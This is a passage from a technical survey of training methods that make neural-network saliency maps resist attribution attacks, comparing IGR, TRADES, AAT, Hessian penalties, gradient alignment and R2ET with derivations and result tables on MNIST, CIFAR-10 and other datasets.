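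2. The hidden units have no bias terms, so a unit that fires for $x$ fires along the whole line from the black image to $x$. The integral therefore changes nothing.
3. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the products of different $w_i$ and $w_j$ are close to zero.
4. With many units, the remaining averages approach the probabilities in the formula.

Normally distributed weights reasonably describe a network before training, but they make the result almost trivial. Each unit then fires with probability one half for any image, and it fires for both images with probability $(\pi - \varphi)/2\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the images. Activation consistency is therefore $1 - \varphi/\pi$, which depends only on the images. At 3.6 degrees, the largest angle for $\epsilon = 8/255$ and pixels that average 0.5, it is already 0.98 before training. So the proposition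 describes a plausible link but does not prove that IGR training makes the same neurons fire for both images.

Measurements on trained networks support the link better. IGR raised activation consistency on all three datasets and for all three adversarial losses. The increase was small for standard adversarial training on MNIST (0.40 to 0.43) and for MART on Fashion-MNIST (0.67 to 0.69), and in both cases IGR also improved the attribution scores only slightly. Activation consistency rose most with TRADES, where IGR also improved the attribution maps most.

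### How much IGR adds to each adversarial loss

Wang and Kong trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each image's IG map five times with the top-$k$ version of IFIA, using 200 steps each time, and averaged the scores. They set $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and $k = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10. Training settings were otherwise the same with and without IGR, so each pair of rows isolates the effect of the cosine term. Cells give top-$k$ intersection in per cent and $\tau$.

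| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 34.35 / 0.185 | 32.00 / 0.152 | 72.21 / 0.558 |
| + IGR | 33.40 / 0.158 | 53.36 / 0.375 | 73.37 / 0.578 |
| TRADES | 36.37 / 0.213 | 57.01 / 0.258 | 78.28 / 0.690 |
| + IGR | 56.13 / 0.454 | 80.62 / 0.657 | 80.26 / 0.694 |
| MART | 32.50 / 0.126 | 58.57 / 0.426 | 76.11 / 0.619 |
| + IGR | 37.34 / 0.185 | 57.97 / 0.432 | 76.56 / 0.633 |

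The effect of IGR ranges from large to slightly negative. With TRADES, it raised $\tau$ from 0.258 to 0.657 on Fashion-MNIST but only from 0.6903 to 0.6940 on CIFAR-10. With standard adversarial training on MNIST, $\tau$ fell from 0.1846 to 0.1582 and top-100 intersection fell by about one point. Top-100 intersection also fell slightly with MART on Fashion-MNIST. Wang and Kong nevertheless write that models with IGR outperform their counterparts on both measures.

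The small gains were not due to a lack of room for improvement. On MNIST, standard adversarial training had one of the lowest scores in the table, and IGR lowered it further. On Fashion-MNIST, MART started at 0.426 and gained almost nothing from IGR.

Some of the largest gains are also measured against unusually weak baselines. On Fashion-MNIST, standard adversarial training had a lower $\tau$ than ordinary training (0.152 against 0.188). The perturbation size may be the cause. Ivankay and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$ instead of 0.3 on this dataset, and their adversarially trained network reached 0.58, though they also used a different network and a shorter attack.

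On CIFAR-10, the choice of adversarial loss mattered more than the attribution penalty. Replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES raised $\tau$ by 0.13, while adding IGR raised it by at most 0.02. In the same experiment, TRADES without any attribution term did as well as IG-SUM-NORM (0.690) and ART (0.688).

Differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret because Wang and Kong report no spread over repeated training runs. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks adversarially from seven weight initialisations and attacked their plain gradient maps. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.8% and 99.1%, but $\tau$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. With AAT, $\tau$ ranged only from 0.18 to 0.28. Given variation this large, the loss on MNIST and the gain of 0.004 on CIFAR-10 could both be chance. The gain of 0.40 for TRADES on Fashion-MNIST is much harder to attribute to chance.

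### When stable attributions and adversarial training coincide

For some models, training with the attribution penalty is equivalent to adversarial training. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, prove that the IG-NORM objective with $\lambda = 1$ equals the adversarial loss when the loss has the form $\ell = g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, $w$ is the weight vector, and $g$ is convex, non-decreasing and differentiable almost everywhere. The attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$.

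The proof is short. Let $z = -y\,w^\top x$, and let a perturbation $\delta$ change $z$ by $s = -y\,w^\top\delta$. Since $\ell$ depends on the input only through $z$, the IG scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x, x+\delta) = -y\,w_i\delta_i\int_0^1 g'(z+ts)\,dt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}\rVert_1 = \sum_i|w_i\delta_i|\int_0^1 g'(z+ts)\,dt.$$

The sum is at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. The integral grows with $s$, because a convex function's slope never decreases, and $s$ is also at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Both reach their maximum at the same perturbation, $\delta = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. There every IG score has the same sign, so nothing cancels and the norm equals the rise in the loss. Hence

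$$\ell(x) + \max_\delta\lVert\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x+\delta)\rVert_1 = g\big(z + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big) = \max_\delta \ell(x+\delta).$$

The theorem covers two-class linear classifiers with the logistic, hinge or smoothed hinge loss. It extends to several classes with a separate binary classifier for each, but not to a softmax over several linear scores, whose loss depends on more than one product $w^\top x$. Chen, Wu and colleagues had proved almost the same theorem the year before, for a $g$ that is differentiable everywhere, which excludes the plain hinge loss.

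No attack can reorder the plain saliency maps of these models, because the gradient of $w^\top x$ is $w$ at every input. An IG map can change only through the pixel values that multiply $w$, and a small attack hardly changes those. So the theorem equates two ways of limiting the size of a change in a setting where the attribution ranking is already mostly stable.

For deeper networks, only half of the result holds. IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$ is always at least as large as the adversarial loss, because the norm is never smaller than the sum. Making IG-NORM small enough would therefore protect the predictions too. In practice it protected them less than adversarial training did, with 24% accuracy under a PGD attack on Flower compared with 42%. This is consistent with the sign that training had not reduced the penalty.

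Adversarial training makes the attribution maps of deep networks more concentrated, which the attribution losses also aim to do. Chalasani and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total. Adversarial training raised the index for IG maps by 0.06 on MNIST and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. It therefore provides part of the concentration that Sarkar and colleagues' contrastive term is designed to produce.

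AAT shows most clearly that stable saliency maps and robust predictions are different properties in deep networks, because its loss does not reward resisting misclassification. The table gives results from Ivankay and colleagues. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Top-$k$ intersection | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
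| MNIST | Adversarial | 92.7 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| | AAT | 0.0 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 69.9 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| | AAT | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 43.9 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | AAT | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 66.7 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| | AAT | 26.9 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 68.2 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | AAT | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

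On four of the five datasets, AAT networks misclassified nearly every image under a PGD attack, yet their maps were at least as stable as those of adversarially trained networks on both measures. The linear theorem therefore does not carry over to these networks. Unlike adversarial training, the attribution term can stabilize maps without making classification robust to attack.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because Ivankay and colleagues tested with a top-$k$ IFIA attack of only seven steps. Wang and Kong's 200-step attack on their own AdvAAT networks gave more mixed results. On MNIST, AdvAAT still had about twice the $\tau$ of standard adversarial training, 0.379 against 0.185. On CIFAR-10 its $\tau$ was slightly lower, 0.548 against 0.558, and adding the Pearson term to TRADES lowered $\tau$ from 0.690 to 0.524.

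## Training for stability without an inner attack

ART, IGR and the other attribution losses described so far run an attack on each batch of images before updating the weights. The losses in this section avoid the attack by either limiting how much the input gradient can vary around a training image or widening the gaps between scores that an attacker would have to close.

### Penalising curvature

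An attribution attack works when a small step changes the input gradient a lot. In a smooth network, the change is the effect of the Hessian added up along the step:

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\le \lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\max_{t}\lVert H(x+t\delta)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\lVert H\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The Frobenius norm $\lVert H\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller, so it gives a looser but still valid bound. In the four-input network with softplus ($\beta = 10$), the spectral norm is about 5.0. Swapping the second and third inputs moves the input vector a distance of 0.014, so the gradient can change by at most 0.071, which is also the actual change.

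Two training penalties build on this bound. Dombrowski's group followed its 2019 paper with a loss that adds an approximation of the Frobenius norm of the logit's Hessian. Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), from 2020, penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the classification loss. Both evaluate the Hessian only at the training image, so the bounds that Joo and colleagues quote for them hold only if the curvature stays about the same over the whole ball. In the ReLU version of the four-input network, for example, the Hessian at the image is zero, but the swap changes the gradient by 1.41.

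Dombrowski's group dealt with the missing second derivative by using softplus, or by treating the second derivative of ReLU as a spike at zero. SSR avoids the zero by taking the Hessian of the classification loss, which curves even when the logits are linear. But this curvature has little to do with the order of the pixels. Take a ReLU network with two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $u$ the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Inside a linear region the Hessian of the loss is

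$$H_\ell = p(1-p)\,u u^\top,$$

whose largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\lVert u\rVert^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 makes it 25 times smaller, and a change in a bias term can do that without altering $u$. The loss gradient is a multiple of $u$ throughout the region, so its pixels keep their order there however large the eigenvalue is. The order changes at the borders between regions, where this Hessian does not exist.

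Computing the Hessian exactly is also out of reach for images, since the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries. For the Hessian penalty in their experiments, Chen, Guo and colleagues use a finite difference,

$$\frac{\lVert g(x+\kappa v)-g(x)\rVert_2}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is small and $v$ is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1. This measures the curvature in a single direction. In the four-input network, every entry of the gradient is positive, so $v$ raises all four inputs equally. The difference between the second and third inputs stays the same, and the estimate is zero although the true norm is 5.0.

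Even an exact Hessian penalty has the same scaling problem as the $\ell_2$ distance, because scaling down the last layer shrinks the Hessian without changing the saliency map.

### The cosine criterion and its bound

Joo and colleagues replace the distance between gradients with half the cosine distance,

$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)\Big),$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite ways. Their Theorem 6 connects it to the Hessian. For a twice differentiable network and a step of small length $s$ in the unit direction $\hat\delta$,

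$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,s\hat\delta)\;\le\;\frac{s\,\lVert H(x)\rVert_F+O(s^2)}{\lVert g(x+s\hat\delta)\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator bounds how far the gradient can move during the step. The term $O(s^2)$ accounts for changes in the Hessian and becomes negligible for short steps. The denominator is the length of the gradient at the perturbed image, because the same movement turns a short gradient by a larger angle than a long one.

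One way to derive the bound is to write $a = g(x)$, $b = g(x+s\hat\delta)$ and $r = \lVert b-a\rVert/\lVert b\rVert$.

1. After rescaling $a$ and $b$ to length 1, the distance $d$ between them is at most $2r$, by the triangle inequality.
2. For vectors of length 1, $d^2 = 2(1-\cos)$, so $\Gamma^{\cos} = d^2/4$. Since $d$ cannot exceed 2, this is at most $d/2$, and therefore at most $r$.
3. A Taylor expansion gives $\lVert b-a\rVert \le s\lVert H(x)\rVert_F + O(s^2)$.

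If a network reduces a Hessian penalty by scaling down its last layer, the Hessian norm and the gradient norm shrink by the same factor, so their ratio and the bound don't change. A small Hessian norm is therefore evidence that the gradients are aligned only if the gradient norm is reasonably large.

The bound is loose, however. Since $d$ is at most $2r$, $d^2/4$ is at most $r^2$, which is much smaller than $r$ for short steps. In the softplus example, $r$ is 0.013 and $r^2$ is 0.00017, while the actual $\Gamma^{\cos}$ is 0.00004. Joo and colleagues plotted a slightly tighter version of their bound, without the remainder, against the measured cosine distance on CIFAR-10 and found that the two rose and fell together, which supports using the ratio as an indicator of alignment.

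Even at so small a cosine distance, the second and third features have still traded places.

### Local gradient alignment

Joo and colleagues train on the cosine criterion directly and add the $\ell_2$ distance:

$$L(x,y)=L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta)+\lambda_{2}\,\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\Big].$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is uniform random noise of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel. One training update runs as follows.

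1. Draw one random $\delta$ for each image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the correct class's logit at $x$ and at $x+\delta$.
3. Add the two penalties to the classification loss at the clean image.
4. Update the weights, which requires a mixed second derivative of the logit.

The $\ell_2$ term keeps neighbouring gradients similar in length, which the cosine leaves free, and so makes the training steps steadier.

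In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already penalised the cosine distance between gradients of the classification loss at neighbouring images, to prevent the sudden loss of robustness that can occur in adversarial training with a one-step attack. Even when these gradients are aligned, the saliency map of a single logit can still change between neighbouring images, because a term common to all logits cancels in the loss gradient.

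### Random neighbours and worst-case neighbours

Joo and colleagues use random neighbours instead of searching for the worst one, and they claim only "probable robustness". A random neighbour has one advantage over the Hessian. Because it lies a finite distance away, it may fall across a border between linear regions, and then the loss reflects the jump in the gradient even in a ReLU network. In the four-input network with $\epsilon = 0.03$, about 35% of random neighbours cross the border where features 2 and 3 swap places, while the classification attack that IGR would use never crosses it.

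With thousands of inputs, random neighbours do much worse. If the Hessian is roughly constant over the ball, the average squared change in the gradient under uniform noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H\delta\rVert_2^2=\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\lVert H\rVert_F^2 ,$$

so the $\ell_2$ term acts as a Hessian penalty that covers all directions equally. An attacker who may also move each pixel by $\epsilon$ can cause a change of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d\,\lVert H\rVert_F$. The ratio of the attacker's maximum to the typical random change is $\sqrt{3d}$, which is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker reaches this maximum when the gradient responds to only one pattern of pixels and all the pixels in it have equal weight.

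The same holds for a border between linear regions. Suppose a ReLU unit has equal-sized weights on all 3,072 inputs and switches on when an attacker uses a tenth of the allowed perturbation. Random noise would have to move the unit almost ten standard deviations to switch it on, so training would practically never sample a neighbour where it is on. Low variation under noise therefore makes an attack harder but can still leave a great deal for an attacker to exploit.

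### What alignment did for the maps

Joo and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network (LeNet) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Every network, including the baselines trained without a penalty, used softplus with $\beta = 3$ in place of ReLU, so the baselines were already fairly smooth.

Their main measure, random perturbation similarity, is the average cosine similarity between the map of an image and the maps of ten noisy copies. The figures below are for noise of up to 16, the largest of three levels. They also ran an insertion test, which starts from a black image, restores pixels in the order of their scores, and averages the probability of the correct class over all stages from 0% to 100% of the pixels. In the attacked version, the order comes from the map of a perturbed image. The attack uses 100 steps, with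 a radius of $4/255$ for LeNet and $2/255$ for ResNet-18, to push the map toward a frame around the edge of the picture. All results are for the plain gradient map.

| Network and data | Added to the loss | Similarity under noise | Insertion (%) | Insertion after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | nothing | 0.760 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| | ART | 0.837 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| | Hessian penalty | 0.872 | 37.6 | 31.7 |
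| | $\ell_2$ | 0.881 | 41.1 | 33.4 |
| | $\ell_2$ and cosine | 0.895 | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | nothing | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| | Hessian penalty | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| | $\ell_2$ | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| | $\ell_2$ and cosine | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | nothing | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| | Hessian penalty | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| | $\ell_2$ | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
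| | $\ell_2$ and cosine | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

On ResNet-18, the full loss raised the cosine similarity from 0.724 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.790 to 0.942 on ImageNet-100. The Hessian penalty reached 0.864 on CIFAR-10 and 0.830 on ImageNet-100. For the full loss on CIFAR-10, the increase corresponds to a drop from about 44 to about 21 degrees in the angle between the gradients with and without noise.

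Most of the improvement over the Hessian penalty comes from the $\ell_2$ term, so measuring the gradient at a finite distance mattered more than making the measure independent of scale. On ResNet-18, the $\ell_2$ term accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on ImageNet-100, and the cosine term adds 0.023 and 0.029, respectively. The scaling loophole, the theoretical objection to $\ell_2$, seems to have done little harm in these runs, probably because the classification loss kept the logits from shrinking far.

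The main measure is very close to the training loss, since both use the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random neighbour. Joo and colleagues also chose the settings for each method that gave the highest similarity on the plain gradient, as long as accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. The high values show that the training carried over to test images, but they don't directly measure $\tau$ or robustness to an attacker. The other similarity measures they name, Pearson correlation and SSIM (an index of visual similarity between pictures), don't count feature pairs either. Under the idealised normal model from earlier, cosines of 0.724 and 0.931 would correspond to a $\tau$ of about 0.52 and 0.76, a substantial gain if real maps followed that model.

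A similarity score can also be high for a bad reason. When Joo and colleagues gave the cosine term too much weight, the network's maps highlighted edges whatever the input was. Their similarity was very high, but their insertion scores were low.

The attacked insertion score is the only score in the table that involves an adversary. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the score by 9.1 points for the unregularized network and 4.5 points for the network with both terms. On ImageNet-100, the drops were 10.0 and 8.2 points, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the similarity scores. On LeNet, the score fell by 6.4 points without a penalty and 7.5 points with both terms, but only 3.9 points with ART. Alignment still had the best score on LeNet after the attack because its score was higher before the attack.

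That higher start is hard to interpret because insertion uses the network's own probabilities. A network that stays confident when it sees only part of an image will score well even with a mediocre map. The score depends on which pixels come early and not on their exact order, so it is more like top-$k$ intersection than $\tau$.

The only direct comparison with min-max training is on LeNet, because Joo and colleagues found ART too computationally demanding to run on ResNet-18. Alignment beat ART on the plain gradient, with a similarity of 0.895 against 0.837 and an attacked insertion score of 35.8% against 34.0%. When they multiplied the gradient by the input, the attacked scores were nearly equal, at 44.8% and 44.6%. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, even the unregularized LeNet had a similarity of 0.980, so there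 was little room for improvement. For small networks, then, random neighbours are about as good as ART's three-step search by these measures. This is encouraging, but it does not show how well the rankings withstand a strong attack.

### Ranking thickness

Every loss that compares whole gradients fails on the near-tie in the four-input network, because a tiny change is enough to reorder two nearly equal scores. R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness) addresses this by widening the gaps between scores. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, tested it on eight datasets.

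Let $I_i(x)$ be the score of feature $i$, here the derivative of the predicted class's probability, and let the features be numbered from the highest score to the lowest at the clean input. The gap between two of them is $h(x,i,j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$. The pairwise ranking thickness is the average gap on the way from $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$, averaged again over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of perturbed inputs:

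$$\Theta(x,i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\left[\int_0^1 h\big(x+t(x'-x),\,i,\,j\big)\,dt\right].$$

The top-$k$ thickness is the mean of $\Theta$ over all $k(n-k)$ pairs of one top-$k$ feature and one feature outside the top $k$. Reordering features within the top $k$ does not directly affect it.

The average gap can stay positive even if two features swap order between $x$ and $x'$. For example, if the gap falls linearly from 3 at $x$ to $-1$ at $x'$, the thickness is 1, although the order is reversed over the last quarter of the path. Chen, Guo and colleagues also define a version that measures the fraction of the path on which the original order holds, which would be 0.75 here. This version is closer to what $\tau$ and top-$k$ intersection measure, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so they train on the average gap.

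### Replacing the samples with a bound

Computing $\Theta$ by sampling is expensive. With $M_1$ perturbed inputs and $M_2$ points on each line, it requires $2M_1M_2$ backward passes for every training example. R2ET replaces the samples with a lower bound that depends only on the clean input:

$$\Theta(x,i,j)\;\ge\; h(x,i,j)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\lVert H_i(x)-H_j(x)\rVert_2 .$$

$H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that describes how the score $I_i$ changes with each input, and $\epsilon$ is the Euclidean radius of the perturbation. The bound comes from approximating each score along the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ by $I_i(x) + t\,\delta^\top H_i(x)$. Averaging the difference between scores $i$ and $j$ over $t$ gives $h + \tfrac12\delta^\top(H_i - H_j)$, and the $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$ that lowers this average most points opposite to $H_i - H_j$.

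That derivation uses an approximation, so the inequality is exact only where the scores change linearly. The four-input ReLU network violates it when the network's output is the score to explain. At the image, features 2 and 3 have a gap of 1 and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives a thickness of at least 1. But along the path to the swapped input, the gap is 1 for the first half and $-1$ for the second, so the actual thickness is 0. With softplus, the formula gives about 0.0001 for this swap, very close to the true value of 0.

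The bound leads to the R2ET loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} \;-\; \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x,i,j) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\lVert H(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The double sum takes little compute because it equals $n-k$ times the sum of the top $k$ scores minus $k$ times the sum of the rest. For scores of $(4,3,2,1)$ and $k=2$, this is $2\cdot 7 - 2\cdot 3 = 8$. Chen, Guo and colleagues estimate the Hessian norm with a finite difference, and report that this adds two backward passes. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, the loss is an ordinary Hessian penalty. The R2ET-mm variant compares only $k$ pairs near the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest, since a feature near the bottom is unlikely to reach the top.

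R2ET uses no outside reference for which features should rank highest. At each update, it preserves the order from the previous one, so the gap term may reinforce whichever features happened to rank high early in training.

### Why a small Hessian is not enough

As the Hessian norm goes to zero, the bound on the thickness tends to the gap $h$, so if two scores are nearly equal, the thickness is nearly zero however flat the network is. Chen, Guo and colleagues use this to argue against relying on the Hessian alone, and the softplus network is an example. Smoothing also cut the gap between features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.05, so the swap still reversed them.

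Both quantities appear in a stronger result from the 2024 paper. No pair of features changes order under any perturbation whose Euclidean length is at most

$$\min_{i,j}\;\frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'}\lVert H_i(x')-H_j(x')\rVert_2}.$$

This is a guarantee for smooth networks because it takes the maximum over the whole ball. For features 2 and 3 of the softplus network, the formula gives 0.0071, which matches the distance to the nearest input at which they tie. Like Joo and colleagues' bound, the expression is a ratio of curvature and gradient, so rescaling the logits does not change it.

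The training loss lacks that property. Chen, Guo and colleagues use a difference because they found that training on the ratio was less stable and hard to bring to convergence. The gap term rewards any increase in the size of the gradient, whether or not the relative gaps change. Their scores are derivatives of a probability, which for two classes equal $p(1-p)u$, so the gaps also widen when the network is less confident. The classification loss and the Hessian term oppose these effects, and the result depends on the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

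### The claimed equivalence with min-max training

Chen, Guo and colleagues state that R2ET solves the same problem as the min-max objective

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{(\delta_{ij})\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{cls}}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x+\delta_{ij},\,i,\,j)\Big].$$

This result doesn't remove the need for an inner search against ordinary attribution attacks, because the proof assumes a much weaker adversary. That adversary has a separate perturbation $\delta_{ij}$ for each pair of features, and the combined length of all the perturbations is at most $\epsilon$. Under a first-order approximation, the best such adversary uses all of $\epsilon$ on the feature whose score is most sensitive. The penalty is then $\epsilon\max_t\lVert H_t(x)\rVert_2$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian row of feature $t$.

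A real attacker makes a single change to the image, which affects every score at once. To first order, this change can reduce a weighted sum of scores $\sum_t l_t I_t$ by up to $\epsilon\lVert\sum_t l_t H_t\rVert_2$, where $l_t$ is positive for top features and negative for the others. When many scores respond to the same pattern of pixels, this reduction is far larger than the effect on any single score.

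The last step of the proof replaces $\max_t\lVert H_t\rVert_2$ with $\lVert H\rVert_2$ because one tends to zero exactly when the other does. However, the two penalties can still favour different networks when neither reaches zero. The proposition therefore explains why R2ET resembles min-max training, but it does not prove that the two are equivalent against IFIA.

Chen, Guo and colleagues also argue that wide gaps slow an attacker down. They construct an attack that tries to close all the gaps at once and prove an upper limit on the number of steps it needs. This limit grows with the range of the gaps, but a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the attack takes longer.

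### R2ET under attack

The experiments use three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), two image datasets, two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP) and a set of retinal scans. The attack lowers the sum of gaps directly, step by step, as IFIA does. The table gives the top-$k$ intersection before and after the attack, in per cent, with $k = 8$ for tabular data and 50 otherwise. "No H" means $\lambda_2$ is zero.

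| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Softplus only | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Fast adversarial | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
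| R2ET, no H | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 73.8 |
| R2ET-mm, no H | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 72.4 |

R2ET beats ordinary training by a wide margin on both image datasets, but so does the Hessian penalty. The best R2ET variant leads the Hessian penalty by 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, and only the CIFAR-10 lead is statistically significant. The standard version of R2ET is two points behind the Hessian penalty on CIFAR-10. The gap term works by itself, since R2ET-mm without the Hessian term reaches 77.7% on CIFAR-10. For image maps, however, widening the gaps and flattening the network seem to give about the same result, and combining them adds little.

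The claim that a small Hessian is insufficient has better support elsewhere. On ADHD, the overlap was 71.6% with R2ET and 58.2% with the Hessian penalty, and on the tabular data the Hessian penalty did slightly worse than ordinary training. The tabular scores need some care, because the top 8 is half of COMPAS's 16 features, so even a random ranking would overlap by half on average. On COMPAS, switching to softplus alone beat every version of R2ET. The Hessian penalty reached 75.0% on BP, but its AUC, a measure of classification quality, was about four points lower than that of the other models.

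In the R2ET network for COMPAS, the correlation between an input's thickness and the number of attack steps before the first pair of features flipped was 0.89, compared with 0.06 for the Hessian norm. This is good evidence that thickness predicts which inputs are easy to attack, though it comes from one model with 16 features. The high correlation is partly expected, since thickness itself measures how well the feature order holds up near the input.

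The attack budgets also affect how the image scores compare with those of other methods. A workshop version, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, on normalised images. Wang and Kong's MNIST attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3, which allows a length of up to 8.4. If the later experiments kept the workshop budgets, R2ET's 85.7% on MNIST was measured under a much weaker attack than the 56.13% of TRADES with IGR.

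Training on plain gradients sometimes made other attributions more stable. On MNIST, the overlap for IG maps rose from 82.8% with ordinary training to 90.4% with R2ET, compared with 89.5% for the Hessian penalty. Chen, Guo and colleagues write that R2ET and its variants are consistently best across explanation methods. On Adult, however, ordinary training had the most stable IG maps, at 71.8%, compared with 54.0% for R2ET.

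The weak scores of adversarial training in the table come from a version that perturbs each image with a single step attacking the ranking, then minimizes only the classification loss on the perturbed image. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose it because its training time is similar to R2ET's, and left out ART, IGR and the losses of Ivankay's and Sarkar's groups because they require too much computation. Their results therefore show that R2ET beats single-step adversarial training, but not whether a full inner search would produce more stable rankings.

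## Setting up the training run and spotting failure

Training with these losses requires choosing an activation function, a perturbation size and a weight for the attribution loss. Published settings differ widely, and a bad choice can make the attribution loss ineffective even while the classifier trains normally.

### How smooth to make the network

Singh and colleagues use softplus with $\beta = 50$ only where they compute ART's alignment loss, and keep ReLU for the classification loss. Joo and colleagues use softplus with $\beta = 3$ everywhere. Softplus supplies the second derivative that ReLU lacks, and $\beta$ determines where that derivative is large:

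$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta''(z) = \beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This is a bump around $z = 0$ with height $\beta/4$. The area under it is 1 for any $\beta$, because the slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1, so a larger $\beta$ makes the bump taller and narrower. In the table, a unit counts as active in the second derivative if its input lies within $2/\beta$ of zero, where the bump is at least 42% of its full height. The table's figures are based on unit inputs that follow a standard normal distribution. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales the inputs over each batch, roughly produces this distribution.

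| $\beta$ | Height of the bump | Units near the bump | Gap between softplus and ReLU at $z=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.231 |
| 20 | 5 | 8% | 0.035 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 3% | 0.014 |

At $\beta = 50$, about 3% of the units supply most of the second derivative, each contributing a large amount. Raising $\beta$ further makes this signal rarer and more erratic until the network behaves like ReLU again. At a small $\beta$, half of the units contribute, but the softplus network approximates the ReLU network poorly. This mismatch matters for ART because the loss aligns the softplus network's gradient, while the user looks at the ReLU network's gradient.

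As Singh and colleagues increased $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, attribution stability and accuracy under attack both rose and then fell. They do not explain the reversal, but the two opposing effects in the table would produce such a peak.

Joo and colleagues avoid the mismatch by testing the softplus network itself. However, softplus with a small $\beta$ can't simply replace ReLU in a trained network. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units of a trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, its accuracy fell to 0%, and they had to retrain it for three epochs (passes through the training data). GeLU bends about as sharply at zero as softplus with $\beta = 3$, so switching to softplus would probably require retraining too.

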